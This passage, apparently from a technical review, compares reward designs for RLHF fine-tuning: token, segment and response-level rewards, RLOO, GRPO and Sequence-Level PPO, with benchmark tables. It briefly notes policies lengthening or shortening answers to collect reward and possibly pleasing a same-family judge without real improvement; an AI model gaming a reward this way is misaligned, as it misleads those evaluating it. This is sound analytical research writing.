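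The neutral target sets the zero point of the reward, which Xu and colleagues' loss does not determine, but a response's total reward still depends on its length. The policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive rewards when the TLCR team removed the negative ones, and shorter responses when they removed the positive ones.

### Results with edited responses

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B and used Claude to compare its responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Their method won 51.6% of the time and ordinary PPO won 46.5%, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. They took the PPO figure from earlier AlpacaFarm results instead of running PPO again, so other differences in training or judging may contribute to the gap. They report that PPO reached its best performance in two hours with token rewards and in four hours without them.

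The TLCR experiments used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with three runs per method. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, TLCR scored 5.04 and ordinary PPO 4.68. A version of TLCR with fixed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 scored 4.89. On 805 AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4 chose TLCR's response over PPO's 77.2% of the time. TLCR scored slightly lower than PPO on the reward model used to train PPO (4.13 against 4.28), so its advantage with GPT-4 didn't come from a higher score on that reward model.

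In both projects, the judge came from the same model family as the editor. A policy that learns to write the way Claude or GPT-4 edits may score well with that judge without being better for users. TLCR also has some support from human evaluation. Five annotators picked the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts and chose TLCR's 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Each label set requires one call to a strong language model per pair. TLCR used 40% of 112,000 pairs for its reward model, which means about 45,000 edits if GPT-4 edited each of those pairs. Neither project reports what the edits cost.

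Reliability is harder to assess. The discriminator matched 81.4% of GPT-4's labels on held-out data, but nobody checked those labels against people's judgements of individual words. Xu and colleagues found that training on edits raised their reward model's accuracy from 58.2% to 85.2%. It isn't clear whether the test pairs were edited too. If they were, some of the gain may come from recognising Claude-2's edits, which is easier than judging two unrelated responses.

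### Critiques turned into rewards

In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reason about a response, write a critique, and list the good and poor phrases that the critique supports. Every token in a good phrase gets a reward of 1, every token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. In one example, the critique faults a summary for leaving out a character's worry about rejection. GPT-4o lists "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor, although the complaint is about something missing.

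The reward model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, learns to write the critique and the list itself. If $z$ is the text of both, the loss is the usual one for language models:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log p_\phi(z_i\mid z_{<i},x,y)$$

During PPO, the reward model writes a critique of each response, and a program converts the phrases listed in the critique into token rewards. Writing this critique takes many more steps than outputting a single score, though Wang and colleagues describe the extra training time as modest.

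They report 82–94% agreement with human annotators, depending on the task. The reward model's agreement with GPT-4o's token labels is much weaker, especially on chat. On UltraFeedback, only 46% of the tokens it marked as negative were negative in GPT-4o's labels, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had labeled negative. On code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed token only makes the feedback sparser, while a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy the wrong way. That is reasonable, but 46% precision is still low. Many of the errors may be neutral tokens, which make up most of a response.

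The table compares Text2Grad with ordinary PPO and with a version in which GPT-4o labelled phrases without reasoning first. The policies are Llama 3 8B Instruct for chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the other tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary.

| Test | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| MT-Bench, chat | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |
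| ROUGE-L, summaries | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programs that pass all tests, code (%) | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |

Text2Grad scored higher than PPO on every test. Its 2.3-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is not much larger than the standard error of a single score, about 1.7 points. With Mistral 7B as the policy, Text2Grad led PPO by far more, scoring 29.4 to PPO's 19.6, while DPO scored 26.2.

When Wang and colleagues labelled individual tokens throughout the response in the summary experiment, about 70% of tokens received a label, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196. Labelling only phrases also cut annotation costs by 85–90%.

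### Q-RM: token scores from ordinary pairs

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), which is trained on the same pairs of responses as an ordinary reward model and so needs no new labels. The researchers designed it because they distrust rewards read from a DPO model. In an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, but small rewards to the numbers that decided the answer.

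They give two reasons for this. First, a DPO model also has to generate text, so the reward it gives a token depends on how probable the token is, and a probable token can still be wrong. Second, dividing by the reference model's probability adds more noise and can produce extreme values.

The explanation about probable tokens is incomplete, because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels any confidence the two models share. If both give a line break a probability of 0.9, its reward is zero. If DPO training raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the reward is $2.3\beta$, and that increase could occur just because the preferred solutions had a different layout. Chen and colleagues show examples but don't measure how common the problem is. In Rafailov and colleagues' example with planted errors, DPO rewards did pick out the right words.

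Q-RM separates scoring from writing. Its model reads the text so far and a candidate token and outputs a score $Z$. In theory, applying a softmax to the scores of all possible tokens gives an optimal policy $\phi^*$, for which $\beta\log\phi^*=Q^*-V^*$. Here $Q^*$ is the reward expected after choosing the token and $V^*$ is the value before it. Computing the softmax would mean scoring the entire vocabulary at every position, so Chen and colleagues assume that the optimal policy is almost deterministic and replace the awkward terms with a constant $\gamma$. The loss becomes

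$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Big(\frac1N\sum_t Z(s_t^w,y_t^w)-\frac1M\sum_t Z(s_t^l,y_t^l)\Big)-\gamma\right)$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=2$. In support of the assumption, they measured very low randomness in a chat model on mathematics solutions. It is less plausible for conversation, where many next words are equally good.

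Apart from the scale $\beta$ and the margin $\gamma$, this is the loss that Xu and colleagues use. They treat the output for a token as that token's reward, which PPO adds to the rewards of later tokens. Chen and colleagues treat it as an estimate of all the reward that follows, so they subtract the critic's value and use the result directly as the advantage. The loss involves only averages over whole responses, so it doesn't determine which interpretation is right. With Chen and colleagues' approach, a token's training signal doesn't have to be propagated back from later tokens.

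The next table gives their results with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the policy. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics benchmarks, so they test credit assignment rather than alignment. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm without a critic. All the reward models had 70 billion parameters and were trained on the same pairs.

| Algorithm and reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
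|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per response | 66.26 | 27.22 | 24.33 |
| PPO, DPO rewards | 68.67 | 27.39 | 25.76 |
| PPO, Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 26.05 |
| REINFORCE, one score per response | 67.55 | 29.60 | 26.53 |
| REINFORCE, DPO rewards | 68.54 | 26.55 | 24.51 |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM | 72.10 | 34.45 | 27.07 |

With PPO on mathematics, Q-RM beats a single score by almost 6 points on each benchmark. Chen and colleagues also report that it learned GSM8K with about one twelfth of the samples. However, the PPO settings they list include $\lambda=0.8$ and a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the usual 1. With a flat critic, a score on the last token fades to 0.14% of its size 20 tokens earlier, much faster than in the RTO experiments. Even with an accurate critic, the discount alone reduces a reward 50 tokens away to 0.5% of its size. If the baseline used these settings, it could hardly train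 the start of a solution. Q-RM avoids this problem because it doesn't pass rewards back to earlier tokens.

The comparison with REINFORCE is fairer, since Chen and colleagues list no discount for it. Q-RM still leads by almost 5 points on both mathematics benchmarks, but by only half a point on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. With PPO, a 2023 method that also averages learned token scores reached 26.46 on that benchmark, slightly better than Q-RM. On Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, Q-RM raised PPO's average reward from 0.561 to 0.596, but this gain is smaller than the reported standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. The evidence for Q-RM is therefore much stronger on mathematics than on alignment.

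Q-RM reduces the need for labels but not for computation. Its reward model is more than 20 times the size of the policy, and Chen and colleagues say it depends on a strong base model. For mathematics, they built the pairs by sampling 108 solutions per problem from nine models and checking the answers.

### Earlier rewards or better labels

The experiments that keep the underlying data or scoring model the same are the most useful for separating the two explanations.

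| Test | Kept the same | One reward at the end | Finer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | The scoring model | 0.130 | 0.081 |
| Win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) | Claude-2's edited pairs | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4's edited pairs | 4.21 | 5.04 |

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on toxicity, best isolates the effect of where rewards are placed. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. The baseline policy received a reward based on the detector's score for the finished text. The other policy was rewarded after each sentence for the change in toxicity. These rewards add up to the same total apart from a constant, so they are a form of potential-based shaping. Toxicity started at 0.192 and fell much further with sentence rewards, even though the texts were at most 48 tokens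 long.

The baseline run used a KL penalty of 0.3, and the sentence-reward run used 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that a heavier penalty makes text more fluent but also more toxic, so the penalty may explain part of the difference in toxicity. It can't explain why the sentence-reward policy was also more fluent. Giving rewards earlier evidently helped here, without any extra labels.

The tests on edited pairs disagree about whether gains come from the edited data or from token rewards. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on the edits scored 51.2%, compared with a baseline of 46.5%. Token rewards added only 0.4 points, far less than the standard error, so almost all of the gain came with the edited data. In the TLCR experiment, the edited pairs lowered ordinary PPO's score from 4.68 to 4.21, while token rewards from the same edits raised it to 5.04.

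A likely reason is that the two comparisons control for different things. Both of Xu and colleagues' reward models learned from pairs. TLCR's discriminator learned from labels on the words GPT-4 had changed, whereas its control had to infer those words from pairs that differ in only a few words. The TLCR result therefore shows that labels on words are useful, but this may be because they add information or because PPO receives the rewards earlier. Adding up TLCR's token rewards and placing the total on the last token, as Zhong and colleagues did with RTO, would distinguish these explanations.

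Text2Grad provides evidence that rewards in the middle of a response can do harm if the labels behind them are poor. Its version without reasoning places rewards in the same way as the full version but learns from worse labels, and it scored more than 3 points below ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on code.

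## Choosing the unit of reward: token, segment or sentence

Any method that gives rewards before the end of a response has to choose how much text each reward covers. Text2Grad did better with phrases than with single tokens, and tokens may be too small in general. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, chooses them by how often strings of letters occur, so it often splits words. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *MA-RLHF* that OpenAI counts a token as about three quarters of a word, so a text has about a third more tokens than words. Even a whole word can be too small, since "Big Apple" means New York City only when the two words appear together.

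A left-to-right reward model has to score a word fragment before processing the rest of the word, but the fragment's value depends on what follows.

### One sentence cut three ways

Suppose a user asks about a wild mushroom and the policy answers "It is unsafe to eat raw." The numbers below are invented, and each row of rewards adds up to 1.2. Entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token.

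| | It | is | un | safe | to | eat | raw | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the token | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| One reward per token | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One reward per segment, shared evenly | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One reward for the response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

A new segment starts wherever the entropy is above 1.75, so the segments are "It is", "unsafe to eat" and "raw." In the token row, "un" gets a negative reward because it could also begin "unlikely to hurt you". In the segment row, the reward model scores "unsafe to eat" only once the phrase is complete. The response is a single sentence, so a reward per sentence would look like the last row.

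PPO largely repairs the mistake about "un", as it does with the word "not" in the RED example, because the correction arrives one token later. The mistake matters more if training uses only each token's own reward.

In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had no example texts to imitate for some tasks, so they trained the policy to choose a token with a high reward of its own at each position. The rewards, between 0 and 1, came from a model trained to rank several responses to the same input by combining the token rewards in each response into one score. Adding up the rewards favours long responses because every reward is positive, so the paper also considers an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum.

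The choice between averaging token rewards and taking a soft maximum also affects how credit is divided among tokens. If three tokens have rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, an average gives each a third of the learning signal, while a soft maximum with a temperature of 0.5 gives 62% to the first and 19% to each of the others. The soft maximum would suit a task where one key word matters more than several mediocre ones, but the preference labels don't show whether a task is like that.

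### Learning a reward for each segment

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, applies this approach to PPO and rewards short segments of text instead of tokens. It starts a new segment wherever the starting model's entropy exceeds a cutoff, as in the example. Tokens that complete a phrase tend to be easy to predict, so a jump in entropy suggests that a new phrase is beginning. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the usual cutoff of 1.75 corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Changing the cutoff can produce all three kinds of reward model. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000, which no model's entropy can reach, leaves the response whole.

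The reward model learns from about 700,000 public preference pairs, without labels for segments. If $a_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ segments and $s_k$ is the text before it, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{K^w}\sum_{k}r_\phi(s_k^w,a_k^w)-\frac{1}{K^l}\sum_{k}r_\phi(s_k^l,a_k^l)\right)$$

This is the loss Xu and colleagues used for edited responses, but applied to segments instead of tokens. Like theirs, it leaves the reward for length partly arbitrary.

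Normalisation deals with most of this. Yin and colleagues scored the segments of 60,000 sampled examples and fitted the mean and standard deviation of the scores as functions of position, $p=k/K$:

$$\tilde r_k=\frac{r_\phi(s_k,a_k)-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)},\qquad \text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma$$

Position matters because responses often open with a greeting or similar phrase that earns a low score. With a single mean for all segments, the policy would learn to drop these openings, which Yin and colleagues warn would produce an "impolite LM".

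After this step, a segment that is average for its position earns about zero. A longer response can still earn a higher total reward, even if its segments score lower. Ignoring differences in position, a response with 10 segments that each earn 0.3 has a total of 3, while one with 40 segments that each earn 0.1 has a total of 4. PPO therefore favors the second response, even though the reward model scores the first one higher.

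Finally, the method divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens and runs PPO as usual, with a critic value, an advantage and a probability ratio for every token. The only change is the unit that the reward model learns to score.

### Four units under one PPO setup

Yin and colleagues trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a separate reward model for each unit of reward. The length column gives the average response length in characters on AlpacaEval 2.

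| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, raw | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.89 | 14.41 | 25.1 | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 31.3 | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 32.8 | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 34.0 | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 27.2 | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Segment rewards scored highest on every benchmark. Token rewards did not clearly improve on a single reward, and scored 4 points lower on Arena-Hard. The standard errors are about 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2 points on Arena-Hard, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

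Phi-3-mini Instruct had already been through preference training. The ranking of the reward units was more regular on two models that had only been trained to follow instructions. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and raw Arena-Hard scores.

| Unit of reward | Phi-3.1-mini, 3.8B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.93 / 14.5 | 16.31 / 10.4 |
| Response | 19.39 / 19.5 | 21.20 / 18.7 |
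| Token | 22.48 / 23.2 | 23.84 / 26.0 |
| Segment | 26.19 / 28.5 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

Here token rewards beat a single reward by 2.6 to 7.3 points, and segment rewards added another 1.3 to 5.3 points. Longer answers may explain part of the advantage of segment rewards on Arena-Hard with the Phi models, but not with Llama 3, where answers were about 620 tokens long under both methods.

In the sentence row, Yin and colleagues also split text at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks, so the experiment doesn't test complete sentences. One of their example answers, a 63-word description of Buddhism, would break into nine pieces averaging 7 words. They put the segments in their better runs at 10 to 22 tokens, "or about 3 to 7 words", although 22 tokens of English would normally be around 16 words. Either way, the two units aren't very different in size, so segments may have done better because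 of where the cuts fall.

Two hybrid runs help separate the effect of the reward model's quality from the effect of where the reward is placed. In one, the segment reward model gave only a single score at the end of the response. The policy scored 27.15 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 30.9 on Arena-Hard, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the segment model isn't better at scoring whole responses, and the gain depends on using its scores throughout the text. This agrees with the RTO result when the whole reward was moved to the last token. The test is slightly less controlled than RTO's because the single score is an average of segment scores, whereas PPO adds up the normalised rewards.

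The other hybrid used an ordinary reward model to score segments. It performed poorly (14.39 and 11.1), and its answers were only 691 characters long. RED also applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, but it rewards the change in score. This run probably rewarded each segment with the score itself. If so, low scores for unfinished text would have accumulated, and stopping early would have increased the total reward.

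The normalisation method mattered more than the choice of unit. Without normalisation, segment rewards scored 19.64 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, far below a single reward for the whole response. Normalising with one mean and standard deviation for all positions gave 17.34. A method that gives rewards before the end of the response can therefore fail in more ways than ordinary PPO, and a weak result for token rewards may be partly due to how they were scaled.

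The full method, which shares a segment's reward among its tokens, scored 31.05 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 34.0 on Arena-Hard. Putting the whole reward on one token lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 25.98 but raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1, with longer answers. Giving the whole reward to every token in the segment led to short answers and lowered the scores to 26.34 and 23.0, respectively.

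Segment size also had some effect. A cutoff of 1.5, which makes smaller segments, produced a weaker policy than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25. But this comparison used the same benchmarks as the main results, which gives the segment method a small advantage.

### The "Token" result for Llama 3.1

In January 2025, Yang and colleagues updated their 2023 paper with two comparisons from the newer work. Both compare a row labelled "Token" with one for a single reward per response.

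| Model | Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | "Token" | 45.81 | 49.3 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Response | 40.77 | 36.6 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | "Token" | 23.84 | 26.0 | 7.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | Response | 21.20 | 18.7 | 7.11 |

For Llama 3, "Token" refers to the per-token method, not the segment method that the newer paper promotes. All three scores exactly match Yin and colleagues' per-token row, while their segment row has 25.11, 30.4 and 7.15.

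The three comparisons above don't include Llama 3.1, so its per-token label needs other evidence. The Hugging Face user yyqoni published a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with PPO on "token-wise" rewards and linked it to Yin and colleagues' preprint and code, so 45.81 and 49.3 are very likely per-token results too.

Read this way, the update is evidence that a reward for each token can beat a single reward, by 5.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.7 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gap is too large for the choice of prompts to explain. The update also weakens the suggestion that token rewards fail on models with earlier preference training, as they seemed to with Phi-3-mini Instruct. But it can't show that segment rewards work better than token rewards, because it has no row for segment rewards.

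### Larger actions with one reward at the end

MA-RLHF changes the action instead of the reward. Chai and colleagues group consecutive tokens into a macro action, a term from research on planning for a series of small steps treated as one decision. The policy still writes token by token, and the learned score still arrives at the end. But the critic estimates one value per group, and all the tokens in a group share an advantage. PPO's probability ratio for group $\omega$ becomes a product:

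$$\rho_\omega=\prod_{t\in\omega}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Grouping tokens gives ordinary PPO when each group contains one token, and approaches methods that treat the response as a single action when one group contains the whole response.

Chai and colleagues tried four ways to form groups:

- a fixed number of tokens
- a random choice of 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens
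- grammatical phrases of up to five tokens, taken from a parse of the text
- a rule that ends a group when the next token would raise its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model.

Grouping tokens reduces the number of steps between the final score and the early tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$ with a flat critic, the first token of a 200-token response receives 0.004% of the final prediction error. If the tokens are grouped in fives, the response has only 40 actions and the first group receives 14%. A comparison at $\lambda=1$, where nothing decays, would help show what other effects grouping has. Grouping also makes clipping stricter. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the ratio for a five-token group reaches the limit once each token has become 3.7% more likely, compared with 20% for a single token.

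The experiments tested Google's Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on summarization, dialogue, question answering and, separately, code. MA-RLHF trained to the level of ordinary PPO 1.7 to 2 times faster and continued to improve. Chai and colleagues report gains of up to 30% on summarization, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering. These percentages probably refer to reward-model scores, which would make them hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4 and human judges also compared responses, but on only 50 prompts per task, so a result near an even split has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

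Grouping by a fixed number of tokens worked best of the four rules. This counts against the argument about meaning, because fixed groups ignore word boundaries. In groups of three, the mushroom answer becomes "It is un", "safe to eat" and "raw." If arbitrary cuts work at least as well as grammatical ones, the gain probably comes from having fewer decisions. However, MA-RLHF never uses a reward model to score a group on its own, which is where a badly placed cut should do the most harm. Yin and colleagues' comparison does use such scores, but it doesn't include fixed-length segments, so it can't show whether their entropy rule matters.

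### The finest unit or an intermediate one

Theory gives some support for smaller units, if people label them. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) considers a learner that gets feedback on each of $m$ segments of an attempt. The learner's regret (the reward it loses while learning) falls exponentially as $m$ grows if the feedback is a yes or no, but more segments barely help if the feedback is the exact sum of the rewards in the segment.

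Judging steps individually can reveal a weak step with far fewer labels than judging whole attempts, if the chance of a yes follows the logistic curve used for preferences. An attempt with ten good steps worth 0.5 each gets a yes 99.3% of the time, and lowering one step to 0.2 reduces this only to 99.1%. Judged alone, that step would go from 62% to 55%, a much easier change to detect. But Yin and colleagues' segment rewards come from judgements of whole responses, so they don't gain this extra information.

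*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong et al., 2024) also proposes segment rewards for alignment, arguing that one overall reward doesn't identify which tokens to reinforce. For reasoning tasks, *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) argues that critics are too inaccurate at single tokens, while one advantage for a whole response is too coarse. This argument supports estimating the advantage over units larger than a token, as in MA-RLHF, but it doesn't concern learned preferences.

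Few experiments compare these units directly on preferences, and they don't all favour the same one. In the RTO ablation by Zhong and colleagues, rewards on each token beat rewards at the end of each sentence, and S2T-RLHF's two judges disagreed on whether its sentence or token stage mattered more. The RTO result is compatible with Yin and colleagues' because the two experiments change different things. Both versions of RTO use the same token rewards, but the sentence version delivers them later, so the larger unit adds only delay. Yin and colleagues train a new reward model for each unit, and a longer stretch of text may be easier to score.

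The best-supported choice for chat is therefore to learn rewards for phrases of several words. The evidence that this works better than learning rewards for tokens comes mainly from one team and three small models, with one reported score per setting. It is less clear whether to give a phrase's reward all at once or spread it over the tokens, since the two options ranked in opposite order on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

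## Treating the whole response as one action

The largest possible action in MA-RLHF is the whole response, as in the bandit view. Supporters of that view argue that PPO's critic and clipping solve problems that hardly arise in preference training, and that a much simpler algorithm does better.

### The case against the critic and the clip

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) begins with the problems PPO was built for, such as video games and simulated robotics. The policy there is usually random at first, and its attempts vary so much that one bad batch can ruin the policy. PPO's critic and clip guard against this, though the critic adds some bias.

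In RLHF, the policy can already write and follow instructions, and at most positions it puts nearly all of its probability on a few tokens. In a choice between two tokens, the variance of the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first. That is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so 25 near-certain tokens add about as much variance as one even choice. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that reducing the variance further isn't worth the bias it would introduce.

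They tested this by training Llama 7B with PPO on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues at four settings of $\lambda$. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the critic adds no bias, and fell as $\lambda$ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This is in line with Kazemnejad and colleagues' result on mathematics.

PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well leaves what Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient, which still gives each token its own advantage, the reward from that token onwards minus the critic's value estimate.

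The last step is to drop the critic. Adding a token to a text is deterministic and the reward model scores only the finished response, so the problem reduces to choosing a response to a prompt, which is a bandit problem. This shows that the bandit view is valid, but not that it is the fastest way to learn. Feedback on individual steps can speed up learning even in a deterministic environment, as when someone points out a wrong turn in a maze.

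### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward. The reward $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate less noisy, and it leaves the estimate's average unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response. The simplest baseline is the average of all the rewards so far.

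REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. It samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The last column is for GRPO, covered below.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus the average of all four | GRPO advantage |
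|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.17 | −1.67 | −1.25 | −1.39 |

Every token in answer A gets an advantage of 1.67, including any that made the answer worse. Answer C has a positive reward, but RLOO lowers its probability because the other answers did better on average. Using a running average over all prompts wouldn't compare answers to the same prompt, and would lower the probability of every answer to a prompt where all the scores are low.

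Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer. Including it does little harm, since each value in the fifth column is exactly three quarters of the value in the fourth. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat RLOO as practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average, because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this factor.

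### RLOO against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on the helpful-harmless dialogues. GPT-4 judged each method's responses to 1,000 test prompts against reference summaries or the annotators' preferred replies. The table gives each method's win rate.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
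| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10, 15 and 32 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 32-point gap seems too large for the critic alone to explain. PPO's answers in that comparison averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, which suggests something went wrong in the PPO run.

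PPO also scored 20 points below vanilla policy gradient, which also has a critic but uses $\lambda=1$ and no clipping. Clipping barely mattered in the other tests, so PPO's lower $\lambda$ or poor tuning more likely explains the gap. The table shows that RLOO performs well, but it isn't a fair test of PPO at its best.

The comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient is a better test of whether partial responses matter. Vanilla policy gradient uses a critic's value for each partial response, while REINFORCE gives the whole response one advantage. REINFORCE scored 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher. These differences could all be due to chance, but REINFORCE also reached consistently higher test rewards.

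Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. But they tested a learned critic, so more accurate value estimates might still help.

The paper's argument also assumes that only the finished response has a meaningful reward. The paper acknowledges that it did not explore combining rewards for intermediate tokens with a leave-one-out baseline. RTO and segment rewards drop that assumption, so the paper's results are evidence against PPO's critic but not against learned token rewards.

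### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which also replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same prompt. It divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this advantage. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.90, so answer A's advantage is $1.25/0.90=1.39$. Unlike RLOO, GRPO keeps PPO's per-token probability ratio and clipping.

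*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a group provides no training signal if all its responses get the same reward. This often happens on mathematics problems that the policy always or never solves. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, but GRPO can magnify tiny differences between their scores. If the four answers in the table had scored 0.52, 0.51, 0.505 and 0.495, their GRPO advantages would be the same, but their RLOO advantages would be 100 times smaller. Differences that small are probably noise in the reward model, so RLOO's scaling looks safer for preferences.

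GRPO can also use finer rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version that scores each step, normalises the scores, and gives each token the sum of the scores for the steps that follow.

### Sequence-Level PPO

RLOO and GRPO have to write several responses to each prompt to get a baseline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, avoid this with a critic that reads only the prompt. In Sequence-Level PPO, the critic predicts the chance $V(x)$ that the policy will solve problem $x$. The policy writes one solution, and every token in it gets the advantage

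$$A=R-V(x)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the critic predicts 0.8, each token in a correct solution gets 0.2 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.8. The policy update is otherwise PPO's, with a separate ratio and clip for each token.

Ordinary PPO at $\lambda=1$ uses nearly the same advantage, but subtracts the critic's value for the text so far. This would make the advantage less noisy if the critic were accurate, but Wang and colleagues found that PPO's critic distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones only near the end.

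They object that the advantage then vanishes for the last tokens, but tokens written after the answer is settled deserve little credit. The problem is that the critic model fails to identify the earlier steps that settled it.

All the language-model experiments are reasoning tasks, not alignment. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

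| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| Sequence-Level PPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| Sequence-Level PPO, 1.5B critic | – | 58.56 |

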